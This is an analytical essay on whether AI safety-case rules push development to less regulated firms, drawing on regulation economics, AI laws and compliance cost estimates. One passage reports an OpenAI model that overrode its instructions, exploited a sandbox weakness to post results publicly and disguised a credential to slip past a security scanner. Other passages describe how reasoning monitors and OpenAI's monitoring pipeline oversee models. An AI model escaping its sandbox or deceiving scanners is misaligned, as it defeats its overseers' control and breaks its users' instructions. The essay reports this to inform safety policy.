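# Do safety-case requirements for new kinds of AI system push development to less regulated developers?

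## What a safety case asks of a new kind of AI system, and whom the rules cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, and railways, offshore oil and gas, military aviation and carmaking followed. In some of these industries, a company cannot get a licence to build or run a plant until a regulator has accepted its safety case. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been discussing whether developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, should have to make one.

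A safety case is hardest to make for a system unlike anything people have tested before. Here, a new system type means an AI system whose architecture or training method differs enough from earlier ones that their safety evidence does not carry over. The novelty premium is the extra cost and delay of assessing such a system rather than a variant of a familiar one. A company facing the premium may accept it or drop the project, or somebody else may take the project up, such as a smaller firm, a foreign one, or one whose product falls into a different legal category. Covered developers are those subject to a given safety rule, and uncovered developers are all others. Displacement is the movement of an activity from covered to uncovered developers because of the rule. The usual precedent comes from banking. When regulators made banks fund more of their assets with their owners' money, some lending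 moved to nonbank lenders, which take no insured deposits and face no such requirement.

### Claim, argument, evidence, setting

Much of the discussion of safety cases for AI starts from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper divides a safety case into an objective (the claim the developer has to establish), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the steps of the argument, and a scope (the setting in which the case holds).

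Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations, whose total measures the size of a training run) and open to anyone with a free online account. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks capabilities that such harm would require. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outsiders who attacked the model, a record of how experts drew up the list of required capabilities, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The setting covers who has access, what monitoring is in place, and a margin for a year of improvement in the tools people build around the model. If improvements exceed that margin,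 the developer needs a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real system.

A safety case needs an argument for why its test results show that the system is safe. If a model fails a biology exam, the developer still has to explain why such a model could not help a person make a weapon, and why it would still fail the exam after users had tinkered with it for a year. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the explanation counts against the developer.

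Under European railway rules, a safety argument can rest on a direct estimate of the risk, a comparison with another system, or adherence to established guidelines, and Buhl and colleagues apply the same three options to AI. The developer of a variant can compare it with the previous model and argue only about the differences, but the developer of a new type of system has no close predecessor and, most likely, no guidelines written for its design. That leaves the direct estimate, which is the most demanding of the three.

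### A tool designed for a few rich companies

*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues for safety cases over ordinary rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run, mostly because of gaps in knowledge. Experts have little confidence in which precise actions would reliably reduce the risk, rules are slow to change once in place, and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. A safety case lets the developer choose the method. This is an advantage for new types of system, because an unfamiliar design does not break the rule merely by being unfamiliar. A rigid test list written around today's language models could be worse for them.

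Safety cases give developers less legal certainty than specific rules do, and Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases often cost developers more. They divide the added cost into the cost of risk management, which should be small for firms that already manage risk well, and the cost of documentation, which templates could reduce. They think developers can bear the total because frontier AI takes so much computing power, capital and expertise that only a handful of well-resourced companies build it, but they add that it is unclear whether this will last.

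That reasoning holds for the industry as it stood in 2024, but it does not help much with displacement, the worry that the cost of a safety case changes who does the work. If small firms end up developing a new type of system, the requirement either covers firms that cannot easily afford it or leaves them out.

The paper also says that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until they can write an adequate safety case for it. It accepts that a system might in theory be safe even though no one can make the case for it, but says such an example is hard to imagine in practice. It seems easier to imagine for new types of system, because the tools for producing the evidence may not exist yet. A developer could then have a harmless system and no way to prove it. The paper also reports little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly view them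 favourably.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the field that invented safety cases, make a sharper criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They accept that frontier AI could use safety cases but think that the AI researchers who borrowed the term left out much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear engineering, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly cover whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions at every stage, with a successful test flight only one check among many.

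Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They criticize a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out novel cyberattacks, because one claim rests directly on evidence with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to splitting a safety case into separate parts for each training phase, since decisions in one phase affect the others.

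Some of this criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do describe the safety case as a living document that developers should begin during design. The critics acknowledge that, but complain that the AI literature as a whole pays little attention to the idea. Their own remedy includes steps for identifying hazards, reducing risk and accepting the remaining risk, but it relies on the same imperfect techniques that developers already use, and its case study covers only two hazards. They also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the industry standards from which other fields derive their safety requirements.

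If the engineers are right, though, the extra safety-case work for a new kind of system starts earlier than most of the AI literature assumes. In one of their examples, managers weigh the hazards of a new architecture, such as one that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow, before anyone builds it. Requiring this would affect the choice of architecture itself, whereas a requirement at release comes after the developer has spent the money on training and has a strong incentive to find the system safe.

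### Why evidence does not carry over

When a developer builds a new type of AI system, past test results may be the first evidence it can no longer rely on. A result describes one model tested in a certain way, and it applies to another model only if the two fail in similar ways. OpenAI ran into the limits of applying past results with a general-purpose model it had trained to work alone for very long periods.

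According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), a model misbehaved during limited, monitored internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model had instructions to post an experiment's results only to an internal chat channel, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to a public code repository. Its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness and then made the submission. Earlier models in the same position had given up. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and openly noted in its reasoning that it was doing so.

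The older controls checked one action at a time, but this model could take steps that each looked acceptable and together led to an outcome no user would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows an entire session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, by the time it wrote, had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

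This is a company's account of its own product, and a replay of known incidents is a weak test for unknown ones. It is still good evidence that passing earlier evaluations can mean little when the way a system works has changed, even if the change is in training and length of operation and, as far as the account shows, not in architecture. It does not measure the novelty premium, since OpenAI gave neither the length of the pause nor its cost. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some of the evidence has to come from limited use. But a developer should have a safety case before using the system at all. Staged access, starting with a few employees, is the obvious way round this problem, provided that the rule allows it and the first stage is itself safe enough.

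Some designs remove a kind of evidence altogether. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a person or another AI system can check that text for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. One threat they identified was a shift to architectures that reason in internal numerical states, which may leave no text to read.

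OpenAI relies heavily on such reading. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its practice dated November 18, defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside firm Apollo Research began assessing OpenAI's models that month. One of the four claims it set out to test was that any reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Without readable text, that claim would need another kind of support, perhaps from direct study of the model's internals. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described that field as nascent and not certain to yield robust evidence. The extra work for such a design might therefore be solving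 an open research problem, with no predictable end date, rather than running more tests.

The contrast with familiar designs is easy to overstate. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model does, so an assessor loses less without it than if the record were perfect. Familiar designs are also getting harder to assess. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, relays OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes more difficult as capabilities rise. Part of the burden that seems to come from a system's novelty therefore comes from its capability, and the developer of a more powerful conventional model would face that part too.

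### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI appears to have publicly gone further towards safety cases for training than any other large developer. In its guidelines of September 28, 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says that structured safety documentation should be a precondition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

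The procedure is more concrete than the word "aspirational" suggests. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for Chinese financial readers, 卜 explains that the case covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague who didn't help write the case then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still introducing this procedure internally at the time.

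The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. This could matter for new kinds of system, because one whose power came from another training method would fall outside the current guidelines, however unfamiliar it was. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be sufficient but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

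By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. It described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI said the requirements slow its releases, and by then it had paused some training and held back a model. On November 16, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed agreements for assessments that complement the safety cases. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

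All of this is voluntary. OpenAI can revise the guidelines when it likes, and they bind nobody else.

### What the laws require

Legislators have asked for less than a safety case. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a yearly framework on how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risks, according to AESOP Academy (2026). A developer must also publish a report on each model before deploying it, and TensorFeed puts the penalty for violations at up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern after amendments brought it close to the Californian text. The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller general-purpose models, but places heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". Under each law, a developer's duties depend on the coverage threshold, the level of computing power or revenue above which a rule applies.

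| Law | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state | January 1, 2027 |
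| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate smaller models | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

None of these statutes requires a full safety case, which is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. A framework describes how a company manages risk across all its models, so a developer can publish one, along with a summary of its tests, without completing that argument. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, it noted that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

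The closest thing to a safety case in the table's legal regimes is a report required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is a safety case in most respects but isn't called one. The Code is not a statute, but companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable and what conditions would make that justification no longer hold.

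The thresholds depend on computation and revenue, so a conventional language model and a wholly new architecture of the same size face the same duties. A new type of system that reached high capability with much less computation would fall below the threshold in California and New York, and might in Europe too, unless the Commission designated it. The Code of Practice is again the partial exception. It reduces some evaluation duties for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, but a provider cannot rely on that similarity if it knows of an architectural difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. Variants of existing models can therefore qualify for the lighter duties more easily than new types of system can, which puts new types at a slight disadvantage.

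The strict requirement whose side effects people worry about is mostly not yet law. As of December 2026, it exists as one company's internal procedure, a voluntary European code, and proposals for further requirements.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who warn that safety cases will push AI development to less regulated developers usually make several claims at once.

One claim is that safety cases cost more for new types of AI system. The long-running model and the problem of unreadable reasoning both make this plausible, but neither includes a cost estimate. The extra cost could also be real but small compared with the cost of training.

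Another is that the premium changes who builds new system types. It might not, because large companies could pay it out of revenue, or everyone could abandon the design and keep improving the old one. If small firms dropped out while large ones carried on, the premium would change who builds these systems, but it would concentrate the work among covered developers rather than push it to less regulated ones, as is usually feared.

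Displacement in the strict sense means that work moves to uncovered developers because of the rule. A new design appearing at a small firm does not establish this, since small firms try unusual designs for many reasons and might have built it anyway. The relevant measure is the displacement rate, which is the share of the activity deterred among covered developers that uncovered developers take up. If the rule deters ten projects and uncovered developers take up four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

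The last claim is that total risk rises as a result, but displacement alone does not imply this. If each of those four projects is twice as risky under its new developer, ten units of risk become eight. At a displacement rate of 60 percent, the ten units would become twelve. Even then, the rule might reduce overall risk, because the projects that stay with covered developers may be safer than they would have been without it.

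## What formal models predict about who develops and how much risk results

A developer that must make a safety case before using a new type of system will go ahead if the expected payoff exceeds the cost of assessment plus the cost of delay. The expected payoff is what remains after the ordinary costs of building the system, adjusted for the chance that reviewers reject the case. The cost of delay is the income lost during the wait, plus any lead lost to rivals.

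Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, gave an example from pesticides. If the tests for a licence cost $20 million and the manufacturer would make only $19 million from sales, it will never submit the pesticide, even if the product is completely safe, so the regulator never rejects it and may never hear of it.

### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Suppose a small firm and a large firm each want to build the same new type of system, and the rule covers both firms. In this invented example, assessing a variant of a familiar system costs $10 million and causes no delay. For the new type, the novelty premium raises the cost to $30 million and adds a delay that reduces the payoff by a tenth.

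| Firm and assessment | Expected payoff | Assessment | Delay | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, at the price of a familiar variant | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Small firm, with the novelty premium | 30 | 30 | 3 | −3 |
| Large firm, at the price of a familiar variant | 400 | 10 | 0 | 390 |
| Large firm, with the novelty premium | 400 | 30 | 40 | 330 |

The delay reduces both firms' payoffs by the same proportion, but the premium stops only the small firm because the large one can spread the fixed cost over far more revenue. Huber saw the same pattern in nuclear power, where approval for one large plant costs less than approval for two plants half its size. He thought this was one reason plants kept getting bigger. By this reasoning, a rule that covers everyone would concentrate new types of system in large companies.

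Now suppose the rule covers only the large firm, as a revenue threshold might. The firm would still have $330 million left over from building the new system, but it could instead use its staff and computers to improve its existing design. Suppose that would bring in $350 million, or $340 million after the cheaper assessment. Without the rule, the firm would build the new system, because $400 million is more than $350 million. With the rule, it would improve the existing design instead, because that leaves $10 million more.

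Whether the large firm's exit leads the small firm to build the system depends on competition. If the small firm would lose $5 million with the large firm in the market but make $30 million without that competitor, the rule has caused displacement. If it would have made money in both cases, it would have built the system without the rule, which has only removed a competitor.

The large firm gave up the new design because it was only a little better than the old one. If the payoff had been $800 million, the premium would not have changed the firm's decision. So the projects most likely to move are those that covered developers consider marginal, while a design that everyone expects to be a breakthrough should mostly stay with covered developers. However, large firms can misjudge a design, and some breakthroughs look marginal at first.

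### When displacement raises total risk

Let D be the number of units of activity that a rule deters among covered developers, and r the risk of each unit. The displacement rate is L, and uncovered work has risk u per unit. The rule removes Dr of risk and adds DLu, so the change in total risk is:

D(Lu − r)

Total risk falls when L is below r/u. In the earlier example, where uncovered work is twice as risky, the break-even value of L is 50 percent. If a third of the deterred work moves, roughly the share economists have found for British bank lending, the rule raises total risk only if uncovered work is more than three times as risky as covered work.

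It is hard to say how u compares with r for AI. A small developer probably has fewer safety staff and less outside scrutiny, but it also has less computing power and fewer users, so its system may be able to do less damage. It may also have fewer assets to lose. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, point out that a disaster can cost more than the responsible firm owns, which leaves some victims without compensation and gives the firm reason to ignore part of the risk. This applies to large companies too, but a smaller disaster is enough to exceed a small company's assets.

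The formula so far leaves out the developers who comply. If N units of work stay with covered developers and the risk from each falls by g, the change in total risk is D(Lu − r) − Ng. For example, if a rule deters ten projects with one unit of risk each, and a third of them move to developers four times as risky, this adds about 3.3 units of risk. If another 40 such projects stay and each becomes a tenth safer, the rule also removes four units, so total risk falls slightly. But if safety cases turn out to be the paper exercise that Feakins and colleagues fear, g is close to zero, and the projects that stay offset little of the added risk.

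The formula also assumes that risks can be added and averaged. This works for pesticide poisonings, which are frequent enough to count, but less well for a single irrecoverable disaster, because one careless developer could account for most of the total risk and nobody could estimate u from experience.

The models also leave out learning. When covered developers abandon a design, they stop studying how to make it safe, and they may have the most money for that research. But everyone could learn from a minor failure at a small developer before larger systems arrive.

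The displacement rate also depends on how quickly uncovered firms can build the same system and when the rate is measured. An uncovered firm might need three years to build what a covered firm would have built in one. The displacement rate would then be zero after one year and could be 100 percent after three. The two-year delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to develop better tests.

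### Old risks that stay in place

When the large firm in the example dropped the new system, it went back to its old design, which has risks of its own. Huber, an engineer who was then a law clerk at the US Supreme Court, based a general criticism of safety regulation on this point. He made it at length in "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", a 1983 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, and more briefly in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers*.

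Huber distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Under standard setting, a company can operate without prior permission, and an agency that wants it to do something more safely has to show that the danger is real. Under screening, the company needs permission before it starts and has to prove that its product is acceptable. Huber found that Congress mostly chose standard setting for old sources of risk, such as cars and coal, and screening for new ones, such as nuclear plants and food additives. A safety case that a regulator can reject is a form of screening.

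The choice of procedure affects how much risk the law accepts. Many products are neither clearly too dangerous nor clearly safe enough, and standard setting allows them while screening keeps them out. Laws that set standards also usually limit the costs an agency may impose on an industry. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that the agency itself estimated would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. The maker of a new food additive gets no such allowance, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse the additive simply because nobody has proved it safe.

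Huber's main complaint is that most new products replace older ones, yet the law can stop regulators from comparing the risks of the two. The FDA banned bottles made of a plastic that leaked small amounts of a carcinogen into the drink. It could not legally compare them with glass bottles, which, according to Huber, exploded and injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber thought Congress made this mistake because people notice when they lose a product they already use, but not when a new one never arrives.

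His point changes the break-even condition. If covered developers replace each deterred unit of new work with a unit of old work at risk s, the change in total risk, leaving aside the gain from developers who comply, becomes D(Lu + s − r). Suppose the old design is half as risky as the new one and a third of the deterred work moves to uncovered developers. The rule then raises total risk if uncovered work is more than one and a half times as risky as covered new work, whereas without the replacement the threshold would be three times. If the old design is riskier than the new one, the rule raises total risk even when no work moves.

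Much therefore depends on whether new designs are safer than old ones. Huber believed that new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". But part of new technologies' safety record comes from products that had to pass a screen, including aircraft, so it can't show how safe new products would be without one. The presumption that new designs are safer is weaker still for AI. New designs are often attractive because they make systems more capable, and some would remove the written reasoning that assessors now read.

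Huber also discussed two objections. Some critics said that nobody can measure these risks well enough to compare them, and he answered that a regulator cannot rationally control what it cannot measure. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a regulator may have decades of injury records for glass bottles and none for a new design. Others said that risks differ in kind, so a rare catastrophe deserves different treatment from a common accident. He replied that an agency making all such distinctions would be paralysed, and that under screening, a paralysed agency would leave the old risks in place.

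Gillette and Krier give a fuller reply, directed mostly at a later article in which Huber argued that newer is generally safer than older. They accept that this is often true if one counts expected deaths and illness. They are concerned with what firms do when nobody makes them act. Harm from a complex technology may be unlikely, delayed by decades, and spread thinly over many people. At 10 percent interest, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in 20 years is equivalent to losing about $150,000 today. A manager has little reason to spend much on preventing that loss, and may have left the company before it occurs. If the harm is also irreversible, society can't correct it by trial and error.

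They argue that Huber and others who wanted courts to defer to expert agencies on such risks had not made their case. They do not conclude that regulators should screen every new product, but their account of weak incentives explains why a government might reasonably be stricter with a new technology than its average safety record suggests.

Huber wanted agencies to compare a new product with the one it would replace. A safety case based on comparison would do much the same, but the developer would still have to pay for evidence about the new system.

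### A rule for one firm in a chain

Regulation can also change which firms do the safety work, even when all of them stay in business. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, which builds a base model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the general developer decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

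In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality. In one example, revenue equals the final level of safety, the two firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The general developer can then build in no safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, about 0.005, so it still takes part. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49.

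A loss of 0.01 is small, but the same equations give a larger loss for a lower floor. A floor of 0.4 reduces final safety to 0.4, a fifth below the level without regulation. If the floor is below 0.375, the general developer would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save, so the floor has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some floor on the specialist alone will lower final safety however the firms split the revenue, provided that both get a share.

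Floors on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the general developer has to raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, each adds 0.5, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Regulation lets both firms commit to this arrangement, which they would have preferred even without a rule but couldn't rely on each other to keep. Each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue, so without the rule the specialist would cut back once the general developer had done its part.

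This favourable result depends on customers paying for safety. Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which performance matters as well, and their numerical examples again show both effects. But the model covers only effort shifting between two firms that need each other. It has no third firm outside the rule, so it can't be used to estimate the displacement rate. If the specialist could buy a base model from an exempt developer, a safety floor on the general developer might just lose it the contract. The risk of backfiring also applies mainly to rules for particular uses of AI. The Californian and New York laws put their duties on developers of large general models, the firms that the backfiring rule leaves out.

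### What drug-style approval takes for granted

All these models assume that the regulator knows which systems exist and who built them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines that assumption by comparing frontier AI with medicines. It defines approval regulation as regulation that requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A mandatory safety case that a regulator could reject would fit that definition.

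Several conditions help this work for medicines. The regulated product is a particular molecule, and the regulator knows which firm is responsible for it. Researchers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Trials are hard to hide, and so are sales, because doctors and insurers check what patients receive. There are also few enough firms for the regulator to supervise.

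Frontier AI meets some of these conditions poorly. Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it is unclear when the changed model becomes a new product. A base model with much the same architecture and data as an earlier one might not count as new. The harms are also harder to list, let alone assign probabilities to. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The regulator may also need to step in before training, because a thief could copy and use an unapproved model, whereas an unapproved drug poses little danger while it sits on a shelf.

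Supervision is imperfect even for medicines. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them. So far, AI developers share much less information than drug companies or banks do.

Carpenter and Ezell are unsure how many developers there will be. Rising training costs could leave a few large companies that a regulator can easily watch, and a big training run uses so much computing power that data-centre operators might detect it. But more efficient algorithms could let many small organisations build capable models, and those organisations would be harder to find and less able to comply with demanding rules.

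They also expect that countries where compliance costs less might attract laboratories and data centres. Because harm from a model can cross borders, they think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Their account of drug approval offers some reassurance. European countries long had weaker requirements than the United States, but Europe became stricter instead of American standards falling to match, and many observers now consider Europe's rules the tougher of the two. If the same happened with AI, fewer developers would remain outside the rules over time, though the change took decades with medicines.

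*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models roughly as American regulators certify aircraft, is more optimistic. It argues that dangerous models need so much investment that there will be few of them to regulate, and that developers all follow much the same steps, which a regulator can supervise one by one. Both points are reasonable for conventional language models, but they would not hold for a new type of system that needed far less computing power and was developed in different steps. *Certified Safe* lists the computing threshold among the proposal's main difficulties.

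### Banks with a way round the rule

Economists have studied what happens when regulators cannot see part of a market, mostly in banking. In the model in *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015), banks borrow more than is good for society because they do not bear all the costs that their failure imposes on people who use bank money for payments. A capital requirement limits this borrowing. *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (Xie, 2022) explains that the banks in Plantin's model can get round the requirement by trading with money market funds, which invest short-term savings.

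Plantin finds that a tighter requirement can push so much activity into this opaque market that total risk rises. It may then be better to relax the requirement until the unregulated market disappears. This is the clearest theoretical case of a safety rule increasing the risk it was meant to reduce, but it shows only that this is possible, not how likely it is. It also differs from the usual worry about AI, because the regulated banks themselves use the unregulated market. The closest equivalent in AI would be a covered developer that moves a project to an affiliate or has its product classified as something else.

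*Markets, banks, and shadow banks* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2019) models which loans move to unregulated banks. In the model, banks can screen borrowers' projects, but outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully they have done so. A bank has more reason to screen carefully when more of its owners' money is at stake. A supervisor certifies a regulated bank's capital, while an unregulated bank has to pay more for private certification. Regulation therefore has a benefit as well as a cost, and banks choose whether to be regulated.

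In this model, the safest borrowers raise money directly from the market instead of using banks. Among the rest, a flat capital requirement costs the relatively safe ones the most, and they may move to unregulated banks. If the requirement rises with the risk of the loan, the riskier borrowers may move instead. In *Discussion of "Markets, banks, and shadow banks"*, Heider (2018) lists among the paper's results that the best requirement for society leaves no unregulated banking, and that current rules are too tight.

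For AI, the comparison suggests that the form of a safety-case requirement affects which projects leave. If compliance costs the same for every system, the requirement would drive out modest projects, including fairly safe ones. If the cost rises with danger, it would drive out the most dangerous projects, which could do the most harm at an uncovered developer. The novelty premium falls between these cases, since an unfamiliar system costs more to assess whether or not it is dangerous. The certification part of the model may also apply to AI. If customers want proof of safety and an official assessment is cheaper or more credible than a private one, some developers will prefer to be covered.

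Begenau and Landvoigt reach a more favourable result than Plantin in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*. In their model, fitted to American data, tighter capital requirements produce more unregulated banking and a safer financial system. Tighter rules make the safe debt that banks issue scarcer and more valuable, so unregulated banks grow and borrow more. But the rules also remove a subsidy that regulated banks get from deposit insurance, so unregulated banks face less pressure to take risks to compete. The best capital requirement in the model is around 16 percent.

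Both models predict that some activity moves, but they differ on whether total risk rises. The favourable result relies partly on deposit insurance, which encourages regulated banks to take risks at someone else's expense. AI developers have no such scheme. Competition might still have a similar effect, because uncovered developers could feel less need to rush if covered ones slowed down. But they could also see a chance to overtake, and their work would then become riskier as more of it moved to them.

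## What safety assessment costs, and what developers say they would do

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of August 18, gives one of the few real figures, unlike the invented prices in the example of the two firms. It puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing a model uses when it runs, including its many attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.

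In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that it thought might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

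The 20 percent is overhead on the computing that OpenAI monitors, not a share of its budget or the price of a safety case. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, the overhead would be about 5 percent of the total. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies a lot between workloads. It tightened the security of its research systems at the same time, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either.

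### Estimates for European and American rules

The published cost estimates for AI laws cover lighter duties than a full safety case. In 2021, the European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" products, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, and appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) reprinted the figures. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of a draft version of the duties on general-purpose models. For the United States, Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) discusses the Commerce Department's estimate for a proposed reporting rule, and his *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) gives his own estimate for the RAISE Act.

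| Estimate | Obligation costed | Firm assumed | Cost | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Quality-management system and conformity assessment for one high-risk product | 50 employees, no such system yet | €193,000 to €330,050 | The Commission, which proposed the law |
| The Future Society | Evaluations, documents and quality management under Parliament's draft | Developer of a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | A policy group that wanted stricter rules |
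| Commerce Department | Quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters | One of 15 covered companies | 333 hours a year | The department, which proposed the rule |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, before its amendment | Frontier developer | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute who criticised the bill |

The Future Society gives the most useful breakdown of compliance costs. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumes five extra staff for three months (€362,500), outside evaluators (about €101,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). A model trained with a hundred times as much compute takes longer to evaluate, but the total cost rises by only about 70 percent, while investment in the model rises from €61 million to nearly €2 billion. Compliance therefore falls from 1.34 percent of the investment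 to 0.07 percent, which is the advantage of size that Huber described in nuclear power.

The Future Society calls these costs negligible, but its figures are rough estimates for a draft that legislators later changed. It also counts the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model. A developer that rented its chips would spend less in total, so compliance would take up a larger share of its spending.

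Academic work often gives a much higher figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives 17 percent as an addition to development costs, and up to €400,000 per system. These figures conflict less with The Future Society's than they seem to, because the percentage depends on the size of the project. A €330,000 bill is 17 percent of a €1.9 million project and under 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

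The American estimates are less reliable. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get about 333 hours per company, but if the rule covered only five companies, the average would be 1,000. Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also suspected that official estimates were too low, so he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and got answers of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

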